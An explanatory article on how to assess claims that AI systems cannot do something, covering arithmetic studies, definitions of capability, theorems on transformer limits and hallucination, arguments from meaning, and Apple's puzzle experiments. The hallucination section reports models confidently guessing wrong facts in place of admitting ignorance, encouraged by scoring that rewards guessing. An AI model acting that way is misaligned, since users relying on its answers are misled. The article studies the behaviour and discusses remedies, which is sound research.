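# How to assess claims about what AI systems cannot do, and what such limits mean for using them

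## What it means to say that an AI system cannot do something

A limitation claim is a statement that an AI system, or a whole type of AI system, cannot do some task. Critics use such claims to argue that a system does not understand what it produces, that people should not rely on it, or that the technology will soon stop improving. Developers use them to justify releasing a model by saying it lacks some dangerous skill. Many disputes over these claims are hard to settle because "cannot" has several meanings, and people on both sides offer evidence for a weak meaning as though it supported a strong one.

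Most of the claims concern language models. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Software picks a high-scoring token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building an answer one token at a time. Many recent models write out intermediate working, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they give an answer.

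A harness, or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps while running in a harness, for instance by sending a sum to a calculator, reading the result and continuing. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

### Four readings of "cannot"

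The sentence "language models cannot multiply long numbers" has at least four readings.

| Reading | What it claims about multiplication | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| No system of this type ever could | No language model, whatever its size or training, could multiply two long numbers | One language model that does it |
| This model could not in any setup | This model would fail with every prompt, every allowance of written working and every tool | One setup in which it succeeds |
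| It did not in this setup | This model gave wrong products when a tester asked for the answer alone | A mistake in the test record |
| It does not do so reliably enough | This model gets many products right but too many wrong for the job in hand | An error rate below what the job allows |

Someone who says that no system of a given type can do a task is claiming an in-principle limit, one that follows from how such systems work. A model that fails at the task in every setup may still have only a contingent limit, which more training, tools or engineering could overcome in its successor.

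Multiplication is hard for a model that has to give the answer straight away, because a digit in the middle of the product depends on many digits of both numbers and on the carry from the column to its right. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers (the network design behind most current language models) to multiply two four-digit numbers with no written working. A two-layer model trained in the standard way got fewer than 1% right, and a twelve-layer model did no better. The same two-layer design reached 100% when the researchers began its training with written steps and then removed them a few at a time, which forced the network to hold the intermediate results internally. The failure therefore came from the training method, and the claim that transformers cannot multiply without written working is false, at least for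 four-digit numbers.

General-purpose models have more trouble with arithmetic when they don't write out their working. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight leading models numerical tasks with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. Without extended reasoning, no model scored above 60% on multiplication, measured roughly as the share of leading digits correct before the first error. Scores rose only when the models wrote out long working, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens per calculation. Kreitner and colleagues could not confirm that the commercial models had used no tools, so they treat the scores as an upper bound. The same uncertainty applies to any claim that a commercial model did arithmetic unaided.

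Models that write out their steps have quickly become better at multiplication. In October 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng said in the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024) that OpenAI's o1 struggled with numbers of more than nine digits, and its GPT-4o with numbers of only four. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) gave ten models 220 multiplication problems, with the same prompt and up to 32,768 tokens of output. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon got every product right, up to 20 digits by 20. Written steps do not help every model, though. The very small Qwen3.5-0.8B solved 23 of the 220 problems without them and 3 with them.

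When a model has a calculator, whether it can do arithmetic depends on its harness (the software that connects it to tools) and not on the model alone. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) treats arithmetic as the most basic case of tool use, and its hard items include multiplying an 11-digit number by a 12-digit one. The tool's arithmetic is exact, but the agent still has to call the tool and pass on the result. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) studied addition in *AI-rithmetic* and found that Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more accurate when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from sums it did without the tool or results it copied wrongly.

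Whether a model with a calculator "can multiply" depends on whether the speaker means the model alone or the model and calculator together. A firm that wants correct invoices cares about the whole system, while someone studying what a neural network can compute has good reason to leave the calculator out.

That leaves reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds on repeated or similar tasks. Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) point out in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* that a system may multiply 47 by 36 correctly and get 89 times 67 wrong. In a simple model of why length matters, each step goes wrong independently with probability *p*, so an answer that takes *n* steps is correct with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is one in a thousand, a calculation of 100 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and one of 1,000 steps about 37%. Bie and colleagues found that mistaken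 carries in long additions largely fit this pattern.

Even the best current scores leave this kind of gap. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 217 of Mohsenvand's 220 problems, and its three wrong answers, all on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits, looked just like its right ones. That may be good enough for homework help but not for payroll. A perfect score on the sample would not have guaranteed correct answers on other problems either. Mohsenvand proves that when each step of a calculation can draw on the steps before it, as in ordinary written working, no finite set of tests can rule out an error on some longer problem. His own system avoids this problem by showing the network only three cells of a worksheet at a time. The network handles all 2,446 possible views correctly, so the system is exact at every length, provided that the conventional software around the network works correctly.

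### What it is to have a capability

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer the fullest account of what it means to say that a model can do something. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single verdict proves little, since he might have guessed correctly or made a mistake because the room was badly lit. A long run of correct verdicts could also mislead if Kevin had seen those vases before and remembered the labels, or if he was sorting them by condition and the forgeries happened to be the shabby ones.

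The badly lit room illustrates the distinction linguists draw between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, the way that ability shows in a given test. A model's performance varies with the wording of the prompt, the method for choosing tokens and much else, and changing any of these can raise a score without changing the model. Such outside influences are called auxiliary factors, and the answer key can be one of them. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal check of 67 models, reported in May 2025 that none had solved the hardest item, a product of two nine-digit numbers. By June 2026 three newer models had a perfect record. The update that reported this also disclosed that the programming language had rounded the expected answer in the earlier run, so the marking could have rejected a correct product.

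Checks can also strengthen the case that a system really lacks an ability. Balter and colleagues gave models the same multiplication problems as text, images and audio. Accuracy often fell close to zero on the harder problems. In separate tests, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, so misreading cannot explain most of the failures.

Harding and Sharadin define a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds across many instances when it tries. By "trying" they mean that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task, and they imply nothing about minds. They propose testing for this by altering the input. The output should change when the alteration matters to the task and stay the same when it doesn't. Suppose a user types "whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34.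 The model's "57" is correct, but it would still be 57 if the question were 24 + 34, so the answer is no evidence that the model was adding.

Evaluators can follow the definition as a procedure:

1. Choose what counts as success and generate many instances of the task.
2. Run them under several sets of conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task.
4. Look for any set of conditions in which the remaining outputs reliably succeed.

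Under this definition, it is easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot. One successful setup establishes a capability, but a claim that the model lacks it covers every setup, including those nobody has thought of. How much a failed search proves therefore depends on how hard the evaluators worked at elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training.

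If a model is trained further, it can be unclear which model the claim is about. Harding and Sharadin count a retrained model as a new one, though they accept that a skill which appears after very little training is indirect evidence that the original already had it. One way to check is to test the model with and without the added training, as was done with the tiny Qwen model. With a small trained add-on and the worksheet, it answered all 220 arithmetic problems. Without the add-on, it passed only 12 of the 2,446 single-step views, so Mohsenvand concluded that the training had taught the model the arithmetic rather than just bringing out a skill it already had.

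The account has weaknesses, some of which its authors acknowledge. Behaviour alone never shows which explanation of an output is best, and for some tasks every change to the input matters, so the test has nothing to hold constant. Another problem is a model trained so thoroughly against producing hate speech that no prompt will ever make it try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest counting only the actions that are practically available to a model, meaning those it has some real probability of producing.

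They also separate a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. A perfect content filter would stop a chatbot from delivering hate speech, but the model would still have the general ability to write it. Kevin could also lack the general ability and still earn his wage at an auction house that handles only vases he has already memorised.

### Three inferences from a failure

Arguments from limitations usually make at least one of three inferences, and often run them together.

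**From failure to lack of ability.** Before concluding from a failed test that a system lacks an ability, one needs to know whether the instructions were clear, whether the system had room to answer, whether the marking was sound, and whether other setups gave the same result. If a model gets a few multiplications wrong when it has to answer at once, that does not show that it would fail if it could write out the steps.

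Whether a missing ability makes a model unfit for a job depends on what the software around it supplies, how often errors get through, who would catch them and how much harm they would do. A model that cannot multiply without a calculator may still serve an accountant well, because the accountant's software has one. A model can also be unfit for a job even though it has the ability, for example if it can add long numbers but gets one in seventy wrong and nobody checks.

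**From a present lack to a lasting one.** A careful test or a thorough study of the workplace describes systems that exist now, so neither by itself supports the claim that later systems will share a limit. That claim needs a further reason, such as a proof about the type of system or a trend that has held up while people worked to change it. Deng's 2024 observations were about o1 and GPT-4o. If they had been read as a forecast of what language models would do with twenty-digit numbers, they would have been wrong within two years.

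### What each side asks of the other

In June 2025 the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan described a pattern he saw in decades of arguments for "fundamental limitations" of neural networks. He was responding to a widely publicised study by Apple researchers of how language models handle puzzles. People who make these arguments first concede that the systems do seemingly impressive things in practice. They then show that current methods miss the clearly correct solution in some theoretical setting, or fail at a simple toy task. They conclude that the impressive results are an illusion, produced by memorised examples and rules of thumb.

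Chan objects mainly to the conclusion, which treats reasoning as something a system either has or lacks entirely. He doubts that he could write out a thousand moves of a puzzle without a mistake, and says he would write a short program to do it, which the models could also do. Failing to carry out a long procedure by hand is a real limit, but a much narrower one than being unable to reason.

He set three requirements for a good argument for a fundamental limit. It should rest on strong empirical trends or on theory that applies to the systems in question, rather than on a handful of toy examples. It should explain why the limit does not show up in the strengths that make people optimistic, such as fluent language, working code and broad knowledge, and why it will matter later. It should also give a reason to expect the limit to survive continued progress and researchers' efforts to remove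 it.

The multiplication claim did well on trends, because repeated studies found that accuracy fell as numbers grew. It did badly on survival, because Chan still listed ten-digit multiplication among the known failures of language models in 2025, and sixteen months later three models multiplied twenty-digit numbers exactly. His conditions suit claims about what the technology will never do, but are too strict for more modest claims. A hospital choosing software this year needs to know how often the software makes mistakes on the hospital's own records, and does not need a theory about its successors. Chan did not think all criticism failed his test, and he named unreliability and sensitivity to the wording of prompts as limits that might turn out to be fundamental.

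Sceptics likewise argue that a high benchmark score, or even many high scores, is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus made this case in February 2026 in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply to an essay in *Nature* which held that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. They argue that the term has historically meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, whereas benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers have strong commercial reasons to train for them.

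They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Psychologists in the 1960s trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them, and the birds went on to sort new photographs correctly, but this did not show that they could reason abstractly. In a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources, the two often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgment while models tended to give a confident rating anyway. Harding and Sharadin allow for the same worry by requiring that success not be a coincidence. Failures can also have different causes. A model's multiplication may be marked wrong because the model lacks the ability, dropped a carry or was graded against a bad answer key. Doubts about general intelligence are still no reason to deny a narrow claim, such as that a model can multiply twenty-digit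 numbers, when it does so on fresh examples.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite analyses from 2023 that found AI systems could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and a projection that automation by AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This economic evidence is the weaker part of their case, because the 2023 analyses predate the agents now in use, and slow adoption could keep productivity growth low even if the systems were very capable.

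## Mathematical and philosophical arguments for fixed limits

Some critics who claim an in-principle limit offer proofs, and others argue from what meaning or understanding consists in. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translates the best-known of these arguments into the theory of computation, the branch of mathematics that deals with what computers can do and at what cost. He separates five reasons why language models might never produce language as well as people do:

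1. The task is uncomputable, meaning that no computer program could do it, however long it ran. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued this about AI in general, starting from Gödel's proof that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.
2. A program could do the task, but its running time would grow out of all proportion to the size of the problem. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that human thought involves the frame problem, which is the problem of working out which facts an event changes and which it leaves alone. In its general form this problem is intractable.
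3. An efficient program exists, but training could not find it from a feasible amount of data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved something of this kind about human-level AI.
4. The model cannot represent the solution, whatever values its internal numbers take. Guerzhoy reads the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, as likening language models to n-gram models, which choose each word by looking only at the few words before it. An n-gram model cannot add two numbers of arbitrary length.
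5. Human language is not a computational process at all, so expecting it from a program is a category error. Guerzhoy files here the claim by Bender and Alexander Koller that training on text alone cannot teach a model what the text means.

Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of sceptical arguments are about learnability, even when they sound stronger. Mathematical results suggest that a large enough network can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. So when someone says that language models lack a picture of the physical world, the only open question is whether training would produce the right mechanism, though the claim may sound like one about what a network could represent. The finding partly reflects his method, since he treats any claim about a missing mechanism as a learnability claim by default. It is still useful, because experiments can investigate how much data,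 and what kind, a model needs to learn something.

Other arguments are too vague to sort. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* in 2023 that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT cannot balance creativity with constraint. They may have meant that no model will ever write what a moral thinker would write, or that a model will not be thinking morally whatever it writes. Only the first reading is a prediction about what models will write. Their example from grammar is easier to check. They expected such programs to take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John will not talk to anyone.

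Even the arguments that Guerzhoy can state precisely are far from proof, usually because nobody has a precise enough account of human cognition or because the relevant theorems concern the hardest cases rather than typical ones.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

The best-established results concern how much computation a transformer can do before it produces its next token. Its layers run one after another, and the number of layers stays the same whether the input has ten words or ten thousand. A longer input gives each layer more to compute in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

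Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, compare a transformer that answers at once with one that first writes out intermediate steps (its chain of thought). They start from their earlier result that a transformer that answers at once, with fixed depth and limited numerical precision, can compute only what a constant-depth threshold circuit can also compute. Such a circuit is an idealised network of switches in a fixed number of layers, where each switch turns on when enough of its inputs are on.

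A shell game shows what this rules out. Five cups stand in a row with a ball under the third. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 1 and 4. The ball moves to position 1, stays there during the second swap, and ends at position 4. Following the ball this way takes one step per swap.

It is quicker to combine the moves in pairs. Any two consecutive moves amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, so one round of combining reduces eight moves to four, a second to two, and a third to one. A thousand moves take about ten rounds, and a million about twenty. This suits a transformer, whose layers do many things in parallel, but the number of rounds still grows with the number of moves, while the number of layers is fixed. Nobody has found a way to track five cups in a fixed number of rounds, and most specialists believe that none exists. If they are right, no transformer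 of fixed depth can track five cups through move lists of every length in a single pass. The argument fails for four cups, because mathematicians know constant-depth circuits that can track them.

Written steps remove the obstacle. After each move the model writes down where the ball is, and the next pass only has to read that position and apply one more move. Merrill and Sabharwal show that the gain depends on how many steps the model may write:

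| Steps the model may write for an input of length *n* | What it can then compute |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing beyond constant-depth threshold circuits |
| About log *n* | Only slightly more |
| About *n* | Any problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory, including the five cups |
| Any number up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

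The last two rows assume small changes to the standard design. "Polynomial time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Theorists usually consider a program efficient if it meets this standard.

A proof about one pass therefore sets no such limit on a model that may write at length, which most leading models now do. It also doesn't rule out success without written steps on inputs of limited size. In a 2025 paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model can solve problems like the shell game if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A deep model could therefore follow quite a long game in one pass. The theorems concern what a network could do with some setting of its internal numbers, not whether training would find that setting.

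Some failures that might be blamed on this theorem have another cause. Constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply two numbers of any length, so the theorem does not explain why models multiply poorly without written working. Models can also fail at counting letters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. But threshold circuits are good at counting, so limited depth is probably not the cause of V3's errors. Kalai and colleagues point to tokenization, because the model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as individual letters.

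### Why models state falsehoods with confidence

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a language model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) argue in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no language model can be free of hallucinations. They treat a model as any computer program that always returns an answer, and assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

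Their proof is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the nineteenth century to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Number the models and number the questions. Then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

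| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 answers | **yes** | no | no |
| Model 2 answers | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 answers | no | yes | **no** |
| Correct answer, by definition | no | no | yes |

Every model in the list is now wrong at least once. The list can include every stage of training of every model that runs in polynomial time, which covers all current ones, so using a larger network or more data does not avoid the error. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the construction by making the correct answer to each question differ from the answers of all models up to that point in the list. Model 5 is then wrong on question 5 and every later question, so it makes infinitely many errors.

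The correct answers in this proof have no connection to the real world, because the construction picks them to contradict the models. Suppose a calculator has never been given the sum 3 + 8 and returns 11. There is a formal world in which the correct answer is 12, and in that world the calculator hallucinates. The theorem shows that no single learning program is right in every conceivable world. Xu and colleagues extend it to real systems, arguing that the formal world is part of the real one, but the diagonal argument does not address whether the facts people ask about resemble the constructed ones.

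Being wrong on infinitely many questions also doesn't imply any particular error rate. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly makes infinitely many errors, yet a user sees one less than once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They accept a slightly stronger form of the impossibility result, but show that enough correct training data can still make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small.

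Their proof relies on a program that memorises the answer to every question below a certain length. If the training questions arrive in the same proportions as users' questions, the program will eventually have seen nearly all the short ones, and very long questions are rare. The data required grows exponentially with question length, and Suzuki and colleagues do not suggest that anyone build such a system. Their result rebuts the claim that the diagonal argument makes hallucination a practical problem, but it helps no more than the original theorem in estimating how often a given chatbot is wrong.

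Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, do derive a minimum rate of false statements. Their proof concerns base models, which are language models that have completed only the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate a large body of text. They compare producing true statements with an easier task, sorting true statements from random errors in an equal mixture of the two. A base model can be used as a sorter by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate as a sorter. A model that cannot sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore produce some false birthdays.

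Birthdays are a hard case because they follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help predict the next. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is a good estimate of the share missing from it, a statistical idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which come to about two percentage points with 364 wrong dates for each person and 100 million training examples. That leaves a floor of roughly 18%.

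That floor applies only if the model is calibrated, which here means roughly that the probabilities it gives to statements match how often such statements occur in the training text. Training a model to imitate text tends to produce calibration, but later training can undo it. Kalai and colleagues therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

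Abstaining also weakens the diagonal argument. Xu and colleagues allow a model to refuse any number of questions, and a model that refuses them all never hallucinates. But if it answers even one question that was not in its training data, they can construct a world in which that answer is wrong.

Models often guess when they could say "I don't know". When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way researchers score models. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. Under that rule a guess can gain a point but never lose one, so developers who train for high scores end up with models that guess.

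"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting the penalty for errors to match. With a threshold *t*, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Under ordinary marking, a model that knows 80 out of 100 birthdays scores 80 if it abstains on the rest and, on average, very slightly more if it guesses. Under the new rule, it still scores 80 if it abstains, but guessing lowers its expected score to about minus 99.

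Training can make a model more likely to admit that it does not know an answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on mathematics problems in which models earned a reward for saying "I don't know". A moderate reward substantially reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. The size of the reward controlled the trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors. A model that lacks knowledge therefore does not have to give false answers, although the user still goes without an answer.

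### Whether training could produce human-level AI

Van Rooij and colleagues make a much larger claim than the hallucination theorems. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build human-level AI under ideal conditions. She has perfect data on how people behave and can use any method of machine learning, including methods nobody has invented yet. Van Rooij and colleagues present a proof that her task is still intractable.

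In the formal version, Dr. Ingenia receives pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person did in it. She has to find a program, no larger than a given size, that responds acceptably to new situations somewhat more often than random choice would. The argument is that if even this is infeasible, matching people closely must be infeasible too.

The proof connects her task to another problem that researchers already knew to be hard. In that problem, one receives a stream of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide whether some short, efficient program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had a learning method that always worked, one could run it on the stream and test the resulting program on new examples. The program would beat chance exactly when the labels had a pattern,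 so her method would solve the hard problem efficiently, which most computer scientists believe to be impossible.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof switches between kinds of data. The informal argument concerns data about human behaviour, but the hard problem involves data from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including sources unlike anything people do. A method that learned human behaviour could fail on those other sources. It would then not solve the hard problem, and the contradiction would disappear. On Guerzhoy's reading, van Rooij and colleagues proved that no efficient method learns every learnable-looking pattern, which computer scientists had accepted since the 1980s.

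He supports the objection by showing that the proof would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human-level AI" with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs, and conclude that this is intractable too, although neural networks learned to do it in 2012. The same substitution would rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

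Van Rooij and colleagues defend their proof by arguing that Dr. Ingenia works under idealised conditions, with perfect data and unlimited choice of methods, so the difficulty of her task is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one. Guerzhoy answers that these conditions make the task easier, but requiring her method to cope with data from any source may make it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues also stress that the proof covers only sources that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy replies that many of these sources are still unlike human behaviour, such as ones that scramble their output with a cryptographic function.

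A better repair would be to show that some human behaviour is unlearnable. People can follow algorithms, and perhaps some of those algorithms produce results that no one could learn to predict from examples. Guerzhoy doubts this. People have little working memory and usually carry out long procedures on paper, and a learner that saw the written steps would have a much easier task. The procedures people follow also tend to be ones for which program code already exists, and that code could be in the training data.

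The objection succeeds against the proof as Guerzhoy sets it out. He acknowledges that it does not show that training can produce human-level AI. A proof that it can or cannot would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, networks designed for images learn well from photographs because their structure suits photographs, but they would do badly on arbitrary data.

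### Arguments from meaning and from world models

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller ask what a system could learn from text alone. They imagine an octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to the messages between two people stranded on separate islands. Once it has become good at predicting their replies, it cuts the cable and takes the place of one of them. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus, which has never seen a stick or a bear, has nothing useful to offer.

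Guerzhoy finds two arguments here, and they differ in what they predict. The first is that training a model only on the form of language "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning". If meaning is a link between words and things outside language, then a system without that link lacks meaning however well it writes. This claim predicts nothing about behaviour. A model could give the stranded islander excellent advice, and Bender and Koller could still deny that it understood the advice. Their denial would not help someone decide whether to rely on the advice, because it gives no information about how often the advice will be wrong.

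The other argument does lead to a prediction, that a model without contact with the world will get facts about the world wrong. Bender and Koller's test case was completing "Three plus five equals". The 2019 model GPT-2 could not do this correctly, and they wrote that the problem was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained on text alone. Guerzhoy notes that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, appears to refute this. He treats the argument as a claim about what models can learn from text. In his view, either more text was enough for GPT-3 to learn something like arithmetic, or text carries more information about the world than Bender and Koller supposed.

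A defender of the argument could still point out that success at small sums is weak evidence about bears and sticks. Many current models also fall outside the argument because developers train them on images as well as text. Bender and Koller left open whether a model trained with images, or with computer code and its expected outputs, could learn meaning.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued in a 2022 position paper that intelligent behaviour needs a world model, an internal model of how things work that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan accordingly. He holds that language models lack one. He connects this with his forecast that they will not lead to human-level intelligence and with his worry about small errors adding up over long answers. Guerzhoy classes the argument as one about learnability, because a large enough network could in principle contain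 a world model, and the doubt is whether it could learn one from text.

Read this way, LeCun's argument implies that models trained on text will do badly at tasks that depend on physical details people rarely write down, and that more text will help little. It is hard to refute because it does not specify how much text would be enough or which behaviour would prove that a model had a world model. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a related argument that is easier to test. He holds that intelligence requires reasoning about interventions, which differs from noticing that two things go together. A falling barometer is a sign of rain, but pushing its needle down will not make it rain. A language model might get that example right because textbooks use it, so a fair test would need an invented device that the model had never read about.

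### Questions to put to a proof

A reader should check which system a theorem describes before relying on it. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer perceptrons, an early type of neural network, cannot compute certain simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on, though networks with more layers can. People have also taken their book, *Perceptrons*, as an argument that deeper networks would never handle complicated functions at any practical size, but the proof did not support that prediction.

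A theorem about a system's limits may not apply once the system can use tools. Xu and colleagues state that their result for all computable models does not apply to one that draws on an outside database or symbolic reasoning software, because it then receives information about the truth that was not in its training examples. But Kalai and colleagues observe that a search engine will not fix a miscount of letters, and that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search finds nothing.

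Many theorems concern the worst case, while users usually meet cases closer to the typical one. A proof that a problem is hard in general does not show that a particular instance of it is hard. Guerzhoy gives the example of satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. It is a standard hard problem, but there is a fast method for formulas whose clauses each have two terms.

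The size of the problem matters just as much. Xu and colleagues say that every current model must fail at certain tasks, such as listing all strings of a given length made from two letters. There are eight such strings of length 3 and more than a trillion of length 40. No person or conventional computer could print the longer list in a reasonable time either, so the limit is not a reason to avoid language models in particular.

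Some proofs also depend on conjectures. The diagonal argument needs none, but the shell-game result assumes that no constant-depth circuit can follow five cups. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument depends on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, which says roughly that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. Nearly all specialists believe this, but nobody has proved it. Guerzhoy thinks sceptics should not take it for granted here, because physical processes on Earth did produce beings that use language. If producing such beings is intractable unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely has happened.

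His argument has a gap, because intractability describes how a problem's difficulty grows with its size, and one success at one size does not rule that out. Evolution also did not work from text, so his argument does not address the narrower claim that text is the wrong material to learn from.

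## Controlled tests in which models fail

Few theorems apply directly to the models people use, so critics often turn to experiments. In a controlled test, researchers make a task harder in one respect, keep everything else the same, and record where a model begins to fail. The best-known recent example is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the Apple study that led Lawrence Chan to set out what a good argument for a fundamental limit would need. The researchers gave puzzles of increasing size to reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Apple released the study that June, and newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal* reported it as a warning about the limits of AI reasoning.

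Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles partly because scores on mathematics tests are hard to interpret, since a model may have seen the questions during training. People did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, but models did worse, which may mean that the older questions had leaked into their training data. Researchers can also set a puzzle's size freely and use software to check every move.

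### Apple's four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of *n* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1, so 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | (*n* + 1)<sup>2</sup> − 1, so 24 for four of each colour |
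| River Crossing | Take *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river in a small boat; an actor may be near someone else's agent only if their own agent is there too | 11 for three pairs and a boat that holds two people |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared similar models with and without long written reasoning: Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its two modes, and DeepSeek's R1 and V3. For some measurements they added OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller DeepSeek model. They report 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and no model had tools. A simulator replayed each list of moves. A list passed if it reached the goal without an illegal move, even if it was longer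 than necessary.

On small puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Past a certain size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning solved nearly all the five-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, typically going wrong after about four.

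The reasoning models wrote out more working as the puzzles grew, but near the point where accuracy collapsed they unexpectedly began to write less, although most were well below their token limit. The drop was largest in o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a basic limit on how much effort these models can put into hard problems.

They also tried adding a solution procedure to the prompt for Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Following a procedure should take less work than finding one, yet the models failed at about the same sizes as before. The Tower of Hanoi procedure fixes every move, but the Checker Jumping procedure has the model try each possible move in turn and back up when it gets stuck, which could take far more steps than the solution itself. Failing to benefit from the Checker Jumping procedure is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot follow instructions.

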